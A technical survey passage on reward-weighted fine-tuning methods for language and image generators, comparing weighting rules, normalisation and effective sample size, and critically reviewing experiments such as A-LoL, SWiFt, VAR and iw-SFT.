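The exponential rules are the most sensitive to reward errors. If a reward model overrates an output by 3 points, the output's exponential weight is about 20 times too large at $\beta = 1$ and about 400 times too large at $\beta = 0.5$. With linear weights, an output that should score 1 but scores 4 gets four times its proper weight. With a threshold or best of $k$, the error matters only if it changes which outputs the developer keeps.

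The exponential and linear rules give equal weights to outputs with equal rewards, so a prompt whose outputs all tie gets ordinary fine-tuning, or no training under the linear rule if all the rewards are zero. Best of $k$ needs a way to break ties, which are the normal case with a right-or-wrong reward. Always taking the first correct answer needlessly discards the other correct ones.

Standardisation breaks down if all the rewards are equal, because $s$ is then zero. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) use the standardised reward itself as the weight, in a method they call SWiFt. They sample three conversations for each task and standardise the three scores. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, and so do rewards of 0, 0 and 100. This protects well against an outlier. But rewards of 0.50,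 0.50 and 0.51 also get the same weights, even though a gap of 0.01 may be only noise.

Exponential weighting can have little effect, as the settings of Hu and colleagues show. They standardised their rewards, then used a threshold of 0 for filtering, which keeps the above-average outputs, and $\beta = 5$ for RWR. With this $\beta$, an output two standard deviations above the mean has only 2.2 times the weight of an output two standard deviations below it. Their RWR run was therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning, while their filtering run discarded a large part of the data.

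Best of $k$ uses only the order of the rewards, so any increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. Its target distribution depends on $k$. For the generator with four possible outputs and rewards 0 to 3, taking the best of four samples gives probabilities of about 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19. The mean reward is 1.71, close to the 1.76 of exponential weights at $\beta = 1$. If all the samples for a prompt are bad, best of $k$ still trains the generator on the least bad one at full weight, whereas a threshold would drop the prompt.

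### Normalising each prompt

Rewards are rarely comparable between prompts. Write $\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)$ for the tilted distribution for prompt $x$ and $Z(x)$ for the average weight of the reference model's outputs. The expected weighted loss on that prompt is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-w(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = Z(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \text{constant}$$

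Each prompt therefore counts in proportion to $Z(x)$, which matters whenever the generator can't match every target.

In filtered fine-tuning with right-or-wrong answers, $Z(x)$ is the share of correct answers. Suppose the reference model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the developer samples 16 answers to each. On average, the filtered dataset has 14.4 answers to the easy problem and 1.6 to the hard one. The generator has most to learn from the hard problem but trains on only a ninth as many answers to it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives the same weighting by accuracy for this kind of training and describes a systematic bias toward easier questions.

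The remedy is to divide by the prompt's own total:

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{k\, w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Every prompt now has a total weight of $k$. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward equalizes the totals less exactly. At $\beta = 1$, a prompt whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 2 still gets about 6.5 times the total weight of one with standard deviation 0.5.

Normalising distorts the weights when $k$ is small. No output can have a normalised weight above $k$, so with two samples the best output in the four-output example at $\beta = 1$ cannot have the weight of 5.9 it should have. Averaged over many such pairs, the normalised weights give a target mean reward of 1.05 instead of 1.76. With 16 samples this rises to about 1.6, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. With a single sample the normalised weight is always 1, so the reward has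 no effect.

Giving every prompt the same total weight can also be a mistake. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and score zero, normalised exponential weights still give them the same total weight in training as the answers to any other prompt. A developer who normalises should therefore drop prompts on which every output fails.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights mean that a few outputs do most of the work. The effective sample size puts a number on this:

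$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 20 outputs have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 20. The formula comes from the variance of an average. A weighted average of independent measurements has the same variance as a plain average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ of them, provided the weights are unrelated to the measurements.

For a large dataset, $N_{\text{eff}}$ as a share of the data is $\mathbb{E}[w]^2/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. In the four-output example at $\beta = 1$, the average weight is 3.43 and the average squared weight is 31.1, so the share is about 38%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 11%. Linear weights give 42%, and a threshold that passes rewards of 2 and 3 gives 20%. With 16 outputs for a prompt, 38% is about six outputs and 11% is fewer than two.

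If the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, there is a simple formula for exponential weights:

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} \approx \exp\!\big(-s^2/\beta^2\big)$$

The share is 37% at $\beta = s$ and under 2% at $\beta = s/2$. Hu and colleagues standardise rewards and use $\beta = 5$, which would give a share of 96%.

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so a high value doesn't show that the data are good. Ten copies of the same sentence count as ten samples, and a dataset in which every output is equally bad has an effective share of 100%. The effective share can even rise when the data get worse. In the four-output example, the best output has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 samples. Without it, the other three outputs have an effective share of about 27% at $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 11% when it is included, because the output that would have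 dominated the weights is gone.

### Capping the weights or raising β

Two common ways to raise the effective sample size are to clip the weights, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some cap $c$, and to raise $\beta$. Both reduce noise by substituting a target distribution that is easier to estimate, but they lead to different targets.

Clipping gives all outputs above the cap the same weight. In the four-output example at $\beta = 1$, a cap of 7.4 gives the output with reward 3 the same weight as the output with reward 2. The effective share rises from 38% to 57%, and the mean reward of the target falls from 1.76 to 1.48. Raising $\beta$ to 1.37 instead gives the same effective share and almost the same mean reward, 1.47, but the best output has a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.13 under the cap. Clipping is therefore better if the highest scores are likely to be mistakes of the reward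 model, and raising $\beta$ is better if those scores are accurate.

A developer can also pick the effective share in advance and solve for $\beta$ by bisection, since the share never falls as $\beta$ rises. In the four-output example, a share of 50% requires $\beta \approx 1.22$, which gives the target a mean reward of 1.57. For bell-shaped rewards, $\beta$ is about $1.2s$ for a share of 50% and $0.66s$ for 10%.

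With one $\beta$ for the whole dataset, the target is still the solution of the KL-penalised objective for that $\beta$. But the amount of noise in the data now determines how strong the penalty is, even though the developer may have had other reasons to want a strong or weak one. Solving for a separate $\beta$ on each prompt is worse because, like standardisation, it gives a prompt with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 the same lopsided weights as a prompt with rewards of 0 and 1.

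Reinforcement-learning papers also use "clipping" to mean limiting the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, as PPO and an offline method called A-LoL do. Du and colleagues criticise this kind of clipping for flattening the differences between rewards. In their example, two answers with rewards of 100 and 99 end up with nearly equal probabilities, while exponential weights at $\beta = 1$ give them 73% and 27%. But the near-equality in their derivation comes from the linear weights $R_1/(R_1+R_2)$ and $R_2/(R_1+R_2)$, which would be nearly equal without any clipping because the rewards are close together and far from zero. The derivation also uses a simplified version of A-LoL with raw rewards, whereas the full method subtracts a baseline, which removes the large offset from zero.

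### Outputs missing from the data

No weighting rule can give weight to an output that isn't in the dataset. If the reference model produces an excellent answer with probability $p$, that answer appears at least once among $k$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $k = 16$, this is about 0.16%. A 50% chance of seeing the answer at least once would take about 6,900 samples.

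Even when a rare answer is sampled, its normalised weight is at most $k$. The target probability of any output, averaged over possible datasets, is therefore at most $k$ times its reference probability. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 1 in 625 on average. The same limit holds for best of $k$. The exact tilted distribution has no such limit, because a large enough reward can make any possible output the most likely one.

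Neural networks generalise, which weakens this point somewhat. A generator trained on good pictures of two green dogs may get better at three red cats, and an answer absent from every prompt's samples can become more likely because it resembles answers that did appear. However, the loss neither requires nor measures this generalisation. If the reference model never generates the right number of objects, its samples include no correct pictures to give more weight.

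One way to widen coverage is to sample more randomly. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the quality of the logged data is critical for offline learning, but the only step they take to improve it is to simulate conversations at different sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is and is unrelated to $\beta$. Another way to widen coverage is to add outputs from people or from better models, as Hu and colleagues did.

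In both cases the weights tilt $\mu$, the distribution that produced the data. Multiplying each weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ would in principle make them tilt $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, but this is impractical for long texts. If the two probabilities differ by a steady 5% per token, the ratio reaches about 17,000 over 200 tokens, and a few outputs end up with nearly all the weight. Hu and colleagues leave the factor out, so the quality of their dataset matters as much as the quality of the reward.

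### VAR's estimate of the normaliser

With several samples from the reference model for each prompt, the natural estimate of $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over them. Du and colleagues use a different estimate in their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), because their training batches have only one answer to a typical prompt. For a batch of $B$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_B$ with answers $y_1, \dots, y_B$, they compute

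$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\!\big(r(x_i, y_j)/\beta\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)$$

and give answer $y_i$ the weight $\exp(r(x_i,y_i)/\beta)/\hat Z(x_i)$. The sum scores every answer in the batch as if it were an answer to prompt $x_i$, including those that people or models wrote for other prompts.

The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)$ is odd. If the $y_j$ were sampled from the reference model for $x_i$, they would already appear in proportion to that probability, and the factor would count it twice. The factor belongs in the formula if the $y_j$ are spread uniformly over all possible texts, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all texts of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Du and colleagues assume that the answers in a large batch are spread this way. That can't be close to true, because almost all possible texts are gibberish, while each batch contains one text written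 for $x_i$ and a few written for other prompts.

This matters because $y_i$ is far more likely as an answer to $x_i$ than the other texts are. Suppose each answer has 100 tokens, and that the reference model gives the tokens an average probability of 0.5 when the answer fits the prompt and 0.3 when it doesn't (averaging in the geometric sense). The full probabilities are then about $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-52}$. Unless a mismatched answer has a reward more than $51\beta$ higher, the sum is practically equal to the term for $y_i$, and the weight becomes

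$$\frac{\exp(r(x_i,y_i)/\beta)}{\frac{1}{B}\exp(r(x_i,y_i)/\beta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)} = \frac{B}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

The reward cancels, leaving a weight that is enormous for answers that are improbable under the reference model, mostly long ones. Each extra token with a probability of 0.5 doubles the weight.

The cancellation is a matter of degree. Let $s_i$ be the share of the sum that comes from answer $y_i$. With the other terms fixed, the weight responds to the reward as

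$$\frac{\partial \log(\text{weight}_i)}{\partial r(x_i,y_i)} = \frac{1 - s_i}{\beta}$$

A proper normaliser, which doesn't depend on this one answer, would give $1/\beta$. If the answer makes up half of the sum, the reward has half its intended effect. If it makes up 99%, the reward has a hundredth of that effect.

It seems unlikely that anyone trained a model with the formula exactly as printed, since an answer of 200 such tokens has a probability too small for a 32-bit number and would need a weight too large for one. The code may use an average probability per token instead, but the paper doesn't mention this. Averaging would greatly reduce the problem but not eliminate it. In the example above, the fitting answer would have a factor of 0.5 and the others 0.3. But a reward model should also give low scores to answers to the wrong question. If the other seven answers in a batch of eight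 score $3\beta$ lower, the fitting answer still supplies 83% of the sum, and its reward has about a sixth of the intended effect.

Du and colleagues tested their estimate in several ways, but never measured how much of the sum came from an answer's own term. The variance of $\hat Z$ fell sharply between $B = 2$ and $B = 8$, which they take as a sign of reliability. But the variance would also fall if one term dominated the sum, because dividing that term by 8 instead of 2 makes $\hat Z$ four times smaller and its variance across examples sixteen times smaller, without making the estimate more accurate.

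They also tested a model with 7 billion parameters, whose average score over four benchmarks was 67.5 with $B = 2$, 68.3 with $B = 4$ and 68.4 with $B = 8$. Replacing the batch's answers with eight fresh samples from the reference model for each prompt gave 68.3. This is the most relevant test because the fresh samples at least answer the right question. The result suggests that the choice of texts made little difference.

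That could mean the batch estimate is good enough, or that the weights hardly mattered in this experiment. Du and colleagues had kept only the best-rated of four answers to each prompt, so the weights had no worse answers to the same prompt to suppress. The benchmark comparison has no result for unweighted training on the same answers, which would have distinguished between the two explanations. Until someone reports the values of $s_i$ or runs that comparison, VAR's benchmark scores are weak evidence for exponential reward weights, because it isn't clear that its weights were exponential in the reward.

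The estimate also requires more computation, since a batch of eight needs 64 reward scores instead of 8. The developer can compute these scores before training only if the batches are already fixed. The reference model also has to process each batch during training. An epoch took 37 minutes, compared with 28 for ordinary fine-tuning, not counting the scoring. Averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over several sampled answers to each prompt estimates the right quantity without reference probabilities, but it requires more generation.

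### Negative weights

Raw advantages and standardised rewards are negative for below-average outputs. Using them as weights makes training lower the probability of those outputs, but Du and colleagues object that the loss then has no minimum. An output with weight $-1$ contributes $+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the loss. This term is −4.6 when the output's probability is 1% and −23 when it is 1 in 10 billion, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce the loss further by making an already negligible output even less likely, and the resulting parameter changes may damage the model's other outputs.

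The paper's first theorem proves that the loss for text can't go below zero when the weights are positive. Its further claim, that the loss reaches zero when the generator always produces the output with the highest weight, holds only if no other output has any weight. Otherwise, such a generator gives zero probability to an output in the data, and its loss is infinite. The loss is lowest when the generator matches the tilted distribution.

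Mukherjee and colleagues standardise the rewards in SWiFt to make the gradients less noisy. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, every output gets a strong upward push, and only the small differences between pushes distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Subtracting the mean removes the common push. At the start of training, this doesn't change the expected gradient, because the common push averages to zero when the data come from the generator itself. They also show that standardising leaves the best generator unchanged if a single generator can maximise the reward on every prompt. Otherwise, dividing by the standard deviation gives more influence to prompts whose rewards vary little.

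What they lose is the lower bound on expected reward, which needs non-negative weights. With standardised rewards $\tilde r$, Mukherjee and colleagues can only bound the size of the error:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\tilde r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde r \log \pi_\theta]\,\Big| \le |C_1| + C_2, \qquad C_2 = b \max\,(u - 1 - \log u)$$

Here $u$ is again $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, $b$ is the largest absolute value of a standardised reward, $C_1$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the maximum is over all prompts, outputs and parameter settings. The proof replaces $u$ with $1 + \log u$, as in the derivation of linear weights, and bounds the resulting error.

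The term $u - 1 - \log u$ is 0 at $u = 1$, 0.3 at $u = 2$ and 6.7 at $u = 10$. It also grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero, reaching 22 at $u = 10^{-10}$. The bound is therefore informative while the generator stays near the reference model, but uninformative once the generator has pushed some output's probability toward zero, which negative weights encourage. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that $C_2$ can be large, and say that the error is comparable to the looseness of the ordinary lower bound. The two may be similar in size, but a loose lower bound understates the expected reward, whereas a negative weight can make the training objective show gains that don't exist.

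For an output with a standardised reward of −1 and a reference probability of 0.1, lowering the probability to 0.01 improves the expected reward by 0.09 and the training objective by 0.23. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves the expected reward by about 0.01 and the training objective by 0.46.

SWiFt is still usable. Its algorithm makes a single pass over the data by default, and a short run with a small learning rate may well end before the runaway begins, although the loss function does not prevent it.

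Adding a constant $c$ to every weight adds $c$ times the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which restores the pull toward the data that negative weights remove. Once $c$ is large enough to make all the weights positive, the loss has a minimum again, at a target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde r + c)$. A larger $c$ keeps the generator closer to the reference model. Using $\exp(\tilde r/\beta)$ as the weight also keeps the benefits of standardising without negative weights.

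For flow and diffusion models, the loss can still have a minimum when some weights are negative. At each location $z$ the loss is a quadratic function of the predicted velocity, and it has a minimum as long as the *average* weight of the images whose lines pass through $z$ is positive. However, the best prediction can fall outside the range of velocities in the data. In the earlier example of two images at −1 and 1, the two lines through the midpoint have velocities −2 and 2. With weights of −1 and 3, the best prediction is $(3\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2)/(3-1) = 4$, twice the speed of either line.

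Standardised rewards average zero, which is a serious problem at the noisiest end of generation. A point in almost pure noise contains little information about the image, so the average weight there is also close to zero. The quadratic term in the loss then disappears, and the loss can fall without limit as the predicted velocity grows.

### One offline run

The procedure below uses exponential weights, normalised for each prompt, with a value of $\beta$ that gives a chosen effective share.

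```
Input:  prompts X, reference model π_ref, reward function r,
        k outputs per prompt, lowest useful reward r_min,
        target effective share ρ (between 1/k and 1),
        cap c (greater than 1)

1. Sample and score, once
   for each prompt x in X:
       draw y_1, ..., y_k from π_ref(· | x)
       r_i ← r(x, y_i) for i = 1, ..., k
       if max(r_1, ..., r_k) < r_min: drop x
       a_i ← r_i − max(r_1, ..., r_k)      # prevents overflow

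2. Choose β
   by bisection, find the β at which
       (Σ_i exp(a_i/β))² / (k · Σ_i exp(2·a_i/β)),
   averaged over the remaining prompts, equals ρ

3. Compute the weights
   for each remaining prompt:
       w_i ← exp(a_i/β)
       w_i ← k · w_i / Σ_j w_j             # average weight is 1
       w_i ← min(w_i, c)
       w_i ← k · w_i / Σ_j w_j             # average is 1 again

4. Train
   θ ← parameters of π_ref
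   for each minibatch M of triples (x, y, w):
       L ← (1/|M|) · Σ_M w · ℓ_θ(x, y)
       θ ← optimiser step that reduces L

Output: generator with parameters θ
```

Subtracting the maximum in step 1 does not change the final weights, because step 3 divides it out. For a prompt with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the normalised weights are 0.33, 0.33, 0.90 and 2.44. Capping them at 2 and applying the last rescaling gives 0.37, 0.37, 1.01 and 2.25, so the final weights can slightly exceed the cap. If all of a prompt's outputs tie, its effective share is 100% for any $\beta$, so bisection may fail to reach a low target when there are many such prompts.

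For a language model, $\ell_\theta$ has to be the sum of the token losses, as in the formula of Hu and colleagues. If the training program averages the token losses instead, it divides each output's weight by the output's length. A 50-token answer then counts four times as much as a 200-token answer with the same reward, and the generator learns to write short answers whether or not they earn higher rewards.

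## Experiments with language models

The most direct way to test reward weighting is to train a generator on the same outputs twice, once with the weights and once without. Few experiments on language models do this. Most compare a weighted run with another method, and the two runs often also differ in their data or starting point.

### Weighted and unweighted runs on the same data

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) directly compared ordinary fine-tuning with reward-weighted methods on the Helpful and Harmless Assistant (HHA) dataset. Each conversation in the dataset has two possible final chatbot responses and a label for the one that people preferred. The reference model was LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on this dataset. Each method trained it further on the preferred responses from 143,000 conversations, using three random seeds. One reward model supplied the training rewards,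 and a larger one scored the results on about 8,200 test conversations.

The reference model had an average score of 44.7. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 51.9, and linear reward weights to 54.8. Scores varied by about half a point between seeds, so the extra 2.9 points are probably real, though they are less than half the 7.2 points gained from ordinary fine-tuning.

The weighted runs also sampled high-reward responses more often. If they sampled responses in proportion to the reward $r$ and then multiplied the loss by $r$, the effective weight was $r^2$. Either technique alone would have given flatter weights.

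A-LoL, the method that Baheti and colleagues propose, replaces the reward with an advantage. A small network on top of the frozen reference model predicts the average reward for each prompt. A-LoL discards every response that scores below this prediction, which was about a third of them, and follows the gradient

$$A(x,y)\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

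on the rest. With the ratio fixed at 1, the score was 56.4. The full method scored 57.3, and a version with a separate ratio for each token scored 57.6. Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from the rewards and the discarding, not from the ratio.

Linear weights did much worse on a second task, replying to Reddit comments. The generator was DialoGPT-medium (355 million parameters), and the reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as fluency and safety. After training on 88,000 upvoted replies, the average reward was 2.95 with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.97 with linear weights and 3.15 with advantages and no ratio. This is probably because these rewards lie far from zero, which affects linear weights but not advantages. A reply that scores 3.4 gets only 17% more weight than one that scores 2.9, or 37% more if the reward is applied twice.

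Using advantages also worked on 87,000 downvoted replies, where the reward reached 3.13. A-LoL discarded 48% of these replies, compared with 36% of the upvoted ones. The measure on this task was the training reward itself, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the model's replies.

Hu and colleagues found in 2023 that RWR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 prompts from a public chatbot site. GPT-4 scored the responses out of 10, with averages of 6.45 for ordinary fine-tuning, 6.05 for filtering and 5.62 for RWR. Human reviewers also ranked RWR last, but they ranked filtering ahead of ordinary fine-tuning.

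This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two models trained on different data. The ordinary model had trained on instruction data. The RWR run continued from that model on a mixture of instruction data and responses from preference datasets, apparently including rejected ones. At $\beta = 5$ the weights were nearly equal, so bad responses kept much of their influence. The study has no unweighted run on the same mixture, which would have shown whether the weights helped at all.

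The reviewers judged answers on richness, clarity and tone, not truthfulness, and these criteria penalise short answers. For example, the RWR model's full answer to whether job creation or technological progress matters more was "Technological progress".

The best offline method in this study puts the reward in the prompt. During training, a tag before each response gives its reward, so the model learns what responses with different rewards look like. At test time, the prompt contains the tag for a reward of 5. GPT-4 rated the responses 7.06, about the same as PPO's 7.02, although this method used the same training mixture as RWR. Bad responses do less harm here because the tag marks them as bad. With the tag for a reward of −5, the same model answered a question about time management with an irrelevant instruction to write Python code.

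RWR took 64 GPU-hours, the reward-tag method 65 and filtering 27.5, compared with 730 for PPO. Only the reward-tag method matched PPO's quality with far less compute. The GPU-hour figures are historical and come from one model, and Hu and colleagues note that they had not fully optimised their PPO system.

### Weighting all samples or keeping the best

Mukherjee and colleagues compared reward weights with keeping only the best conversation for each task when teaching a question-answering system to ask clarifying questions. They took 500 tasks from each of six benchmarks and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each task three times, each time in a three-step conversation. GPT-4o rated the conversations, and its overall rating was the reward. ReFit uses this reward as a linear weight, while SWiFt first standardises it across the three attempts.

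The filtering baseline, STaR-GATE, fine-tunes on the highest-rated conversations, and a second version adds distillation. The comparison also includes a stepwise form of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it needs no separate reward model.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors mostly between 2 and 4 points. In the rows marked "reasoning", the prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning.

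| Benchmark | SWiFt | ReFit | STaR-GATE | STaR-GATE, distilled | Stepwise DPO | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, reasoning | 79.9 | 78.9 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, reasoning | 70.3 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 27.7 |
| OpenBookQA, reasoning | 68.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 36.3 |
| SciQA, reasoning | 92.5 | 91.6 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 49.6 |
| CoSQL, reasoning | 65.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 20.0 |
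| MathDial, reasoning | 19.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 77.8 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 56.5 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 51.7 | 43.3 |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve tests, six with reasoning and six without. With reasoning, it beat the plain version of STaR-GATE by an average of 8.6 points. On the table's three benchmarks without reasoning, its average lead was only 1.1 points.

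Mukherjee and colleagues attribute their gains to using the full reward instead of a cutoff. This explanation is less convincing for ReFit. Conversations rated 6 and 8 out of 10 get weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so ReFit is close to ordinary fine-tuning on all three attempts. Its lead over filtering could come mostly from keeping more of the conversations. The study doesn't include an unweighted run on all the attempts, which would settle this.

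The evidence that standardising helps is also thin. Mukherjee and colleagues call ReFit significantly worse than SWiFt in three tests. In two of these, OpenBookQA with reasoning and MMLU without it, the gaps are about 3 points and each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The clearest gap in the table is on MathDial, where SWiFt scored 19.3% and ReFit 8.7%, but it is not among the three. They suggest the differences are small because the optimiser adjusts to the size of the gradients. This would correct for the scale of the rewards, but not for the offset that makes linear weights nearly equal.

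The large gains over the untrained model may come partly from formatting. On MMLU with reasoning, accuracy rose from 28% to 70%, but GPT-4o's rating of whether the model chose the correct answer fell slightly, from 6.57 to 6.42. One explanation is that the untrained model often reached the right answer but didn't state it in the form the accuracy check required.

The experiment is also a weak test of clarifying questions. The simulated user first asks for a solution, then encourages deeper thinking, then asks for a final answer. This script gives the model no new information, however good its questions are.

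### Comparisons with DPO and online training

In the study by Baheti and colleagues, DPO scored 58.6 on the HHA test set and the best version of A-LoL scored 57.9. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a controlled comparison of filtered fine-tuning and online training, counts a difference only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds and has the same sign on a separate, harder test set. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, DPO's 0.7-point lead does not meet the first condition, but the 2.9-point gain from linear weights does.

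A-LoL did slightly better than DPO in human evaluation. Judges preferred responses from its per-token version to the dataset's own responses in 49% of helpfulness comparisons and 63% of safety comparisons, compared with 48% and 53% for DPO. The safety figures are imprecise because they come from fewer than 50 comparisons for each method.

Du and colleagues claim a larger advantage for VAR, their exponentially weighted method. They trained Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion on OffsetBias, then tested them on HHA. OffsetBias has 8,500 examples and is designed to counter common biases of reward models, such as a preference for long answers.

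They avoided the HHA training set because the reward model sometimes scored the preferred response lower than the rejected one. That is reasonable for a method that relies on these scores, but it also makes the test more favourable to VAR. DPO learns from the preference labels alone, so the bad scores would not have affected it directly.

Du and colleagues report in the abstract that VAR beats DPO by an average of 7.16%, and they mention this figure alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the figure matches a different experiment, in which they trained two 7-billion-parameter models on another dataset and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. VAR's average lead was 3.34 points on Llama2-7B and 10.98 on Qwen2.5-7B, and the mean of the two is 7.16.

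Most of the Qwen gap comes from coding. DPO cut the model's coding score from 64.6 to 33.5, while VAR raised it to 68.9. But VAR lowered the model's mathematics score from 86.1 to 74.3.

On HHA, VAR had a higher average reward than DPO in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the mean gap was 6.4 points. The mean gap was 5.0 points without the 32-billion-parameter model, for which both DPO runs had lower rewards than the untrained version.

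The model that scored these outputs also supplied VAR's training rewards, and it had been trained on OffsetBias. VAR may therefore have learned to produce answers that this particular model scores highly. A separate test with GPT-4o as judge is better evidence. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B, VAR won 71% of its comparisons and DPO won 49%. DPO's answers tended to be longer, so a judging bias toward longer answers is unlikely to explain VAR's lead.

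DPO may have been a weak baseline, though, because Du and colleagues used the same learning rates for both methods, and DPO often needs a smaller one than likelihood training. Its validation reward began to fall early in training. They interpret this as instability, but it could also mean that the learning rate was too high. Results on two general chat benchmarks were mixed. DPO scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 (8.7% against 8.3%, after a correction for length), and VAR scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.8% against 8.6%).

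The HHA tables also have no score for ordinary, unweighted fine-tuning alone, so they don't show how much the reward weights add to its effect. That effect is large on this measure, since fine-tuning the four Llama models this way before VAR raised their scores by 3.5 to 8.4 points.

The claimed speedup of "over 5×" is relative to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. An epoch on Qwen2.5-3B took 174 minutes with GRPO and 42 with VAR, a factor of 4.1. On Llama3.2-3B, the times were 188 and 37 minutes, a factor of 5.1. The claim holds for only one of the two models, and it is about time per epoch, not time to reach the same quality.

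GRPO scored higher on Qwen (68.2 against 67.2) and lower on Llama (60.3 against 61.5). The Llama result looks odd because DPO scored 69.0 when it started from a fine-tuned model, as GRPO did here. The scores for the untrained Llama model in this comparison are also identical to those for Qwen2.5-0.5B in another table, which suggests a copying error.

### Weights from the model's own probabilities

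The weights in the methods so far depend on a score for the output. Some related methods instead take their weights from the probabilities that the generator assigns to the training data. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) starts from the lower bound on expected reward, with a reward of 1 for every example that passed curation. It proposes importance-weighted fine-tuning (iw-SFT) to keep the bound tight as the generator changes.

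*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a form of iw-SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. The ratio is limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. It is 1 at the start, so training begins as ordinary fine-tuning. A token that has become 50% more likely gets a weight of 1.5, so iw-SFT reinforces changes that training has already made. The basic version needs only a curated dataset, but iw-SFT can also use quality scores.

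Qin and Springenberg trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Qin and Springenberg also compare it with s1.1-32B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without these weights:

| Benchmark | s1.1-32B | iw-SFT-32B | Difference in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 56.7% | 66.7% | +3 |
| AIME 2025 I (15 problems) | 60.0% | 53.3% | −1 |
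| MATH500 (500 problems) | 95.4% | 94.8% | −3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 problems) | 63.6% | 64.1% | +1 |

The differences add up to zero, so the headline gain on AIME 2024 is weak evidence that the weights improve reasoning in general.

Later work has used iw-SFT as a baseline. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that iw-SFT behaved much like the paper's own method during training but finished with worse results, scoring 17.6% on AIME 2024 and 20.3% on AIME 2025. These scores can't be compared with the 66.7% above because the training setups differed. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes tying the weights to the base model to limit the high variance of importance weights.

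Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which *On the Generalization of SFT* introduced, uses no external feedback at all. It rests on an identity that *GFT* (2026) also derives. For a demonstration $y^*$, the ordinary fine-tuning gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

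The right-hand side has the form of online reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The factor $1/\pi_\theta$ becomes huge when the generator assigns the demonstration a low probability. DFT counteracts this by multiplying each token's loss by that token's current probability $p$, which is held constant when computing the gradient.

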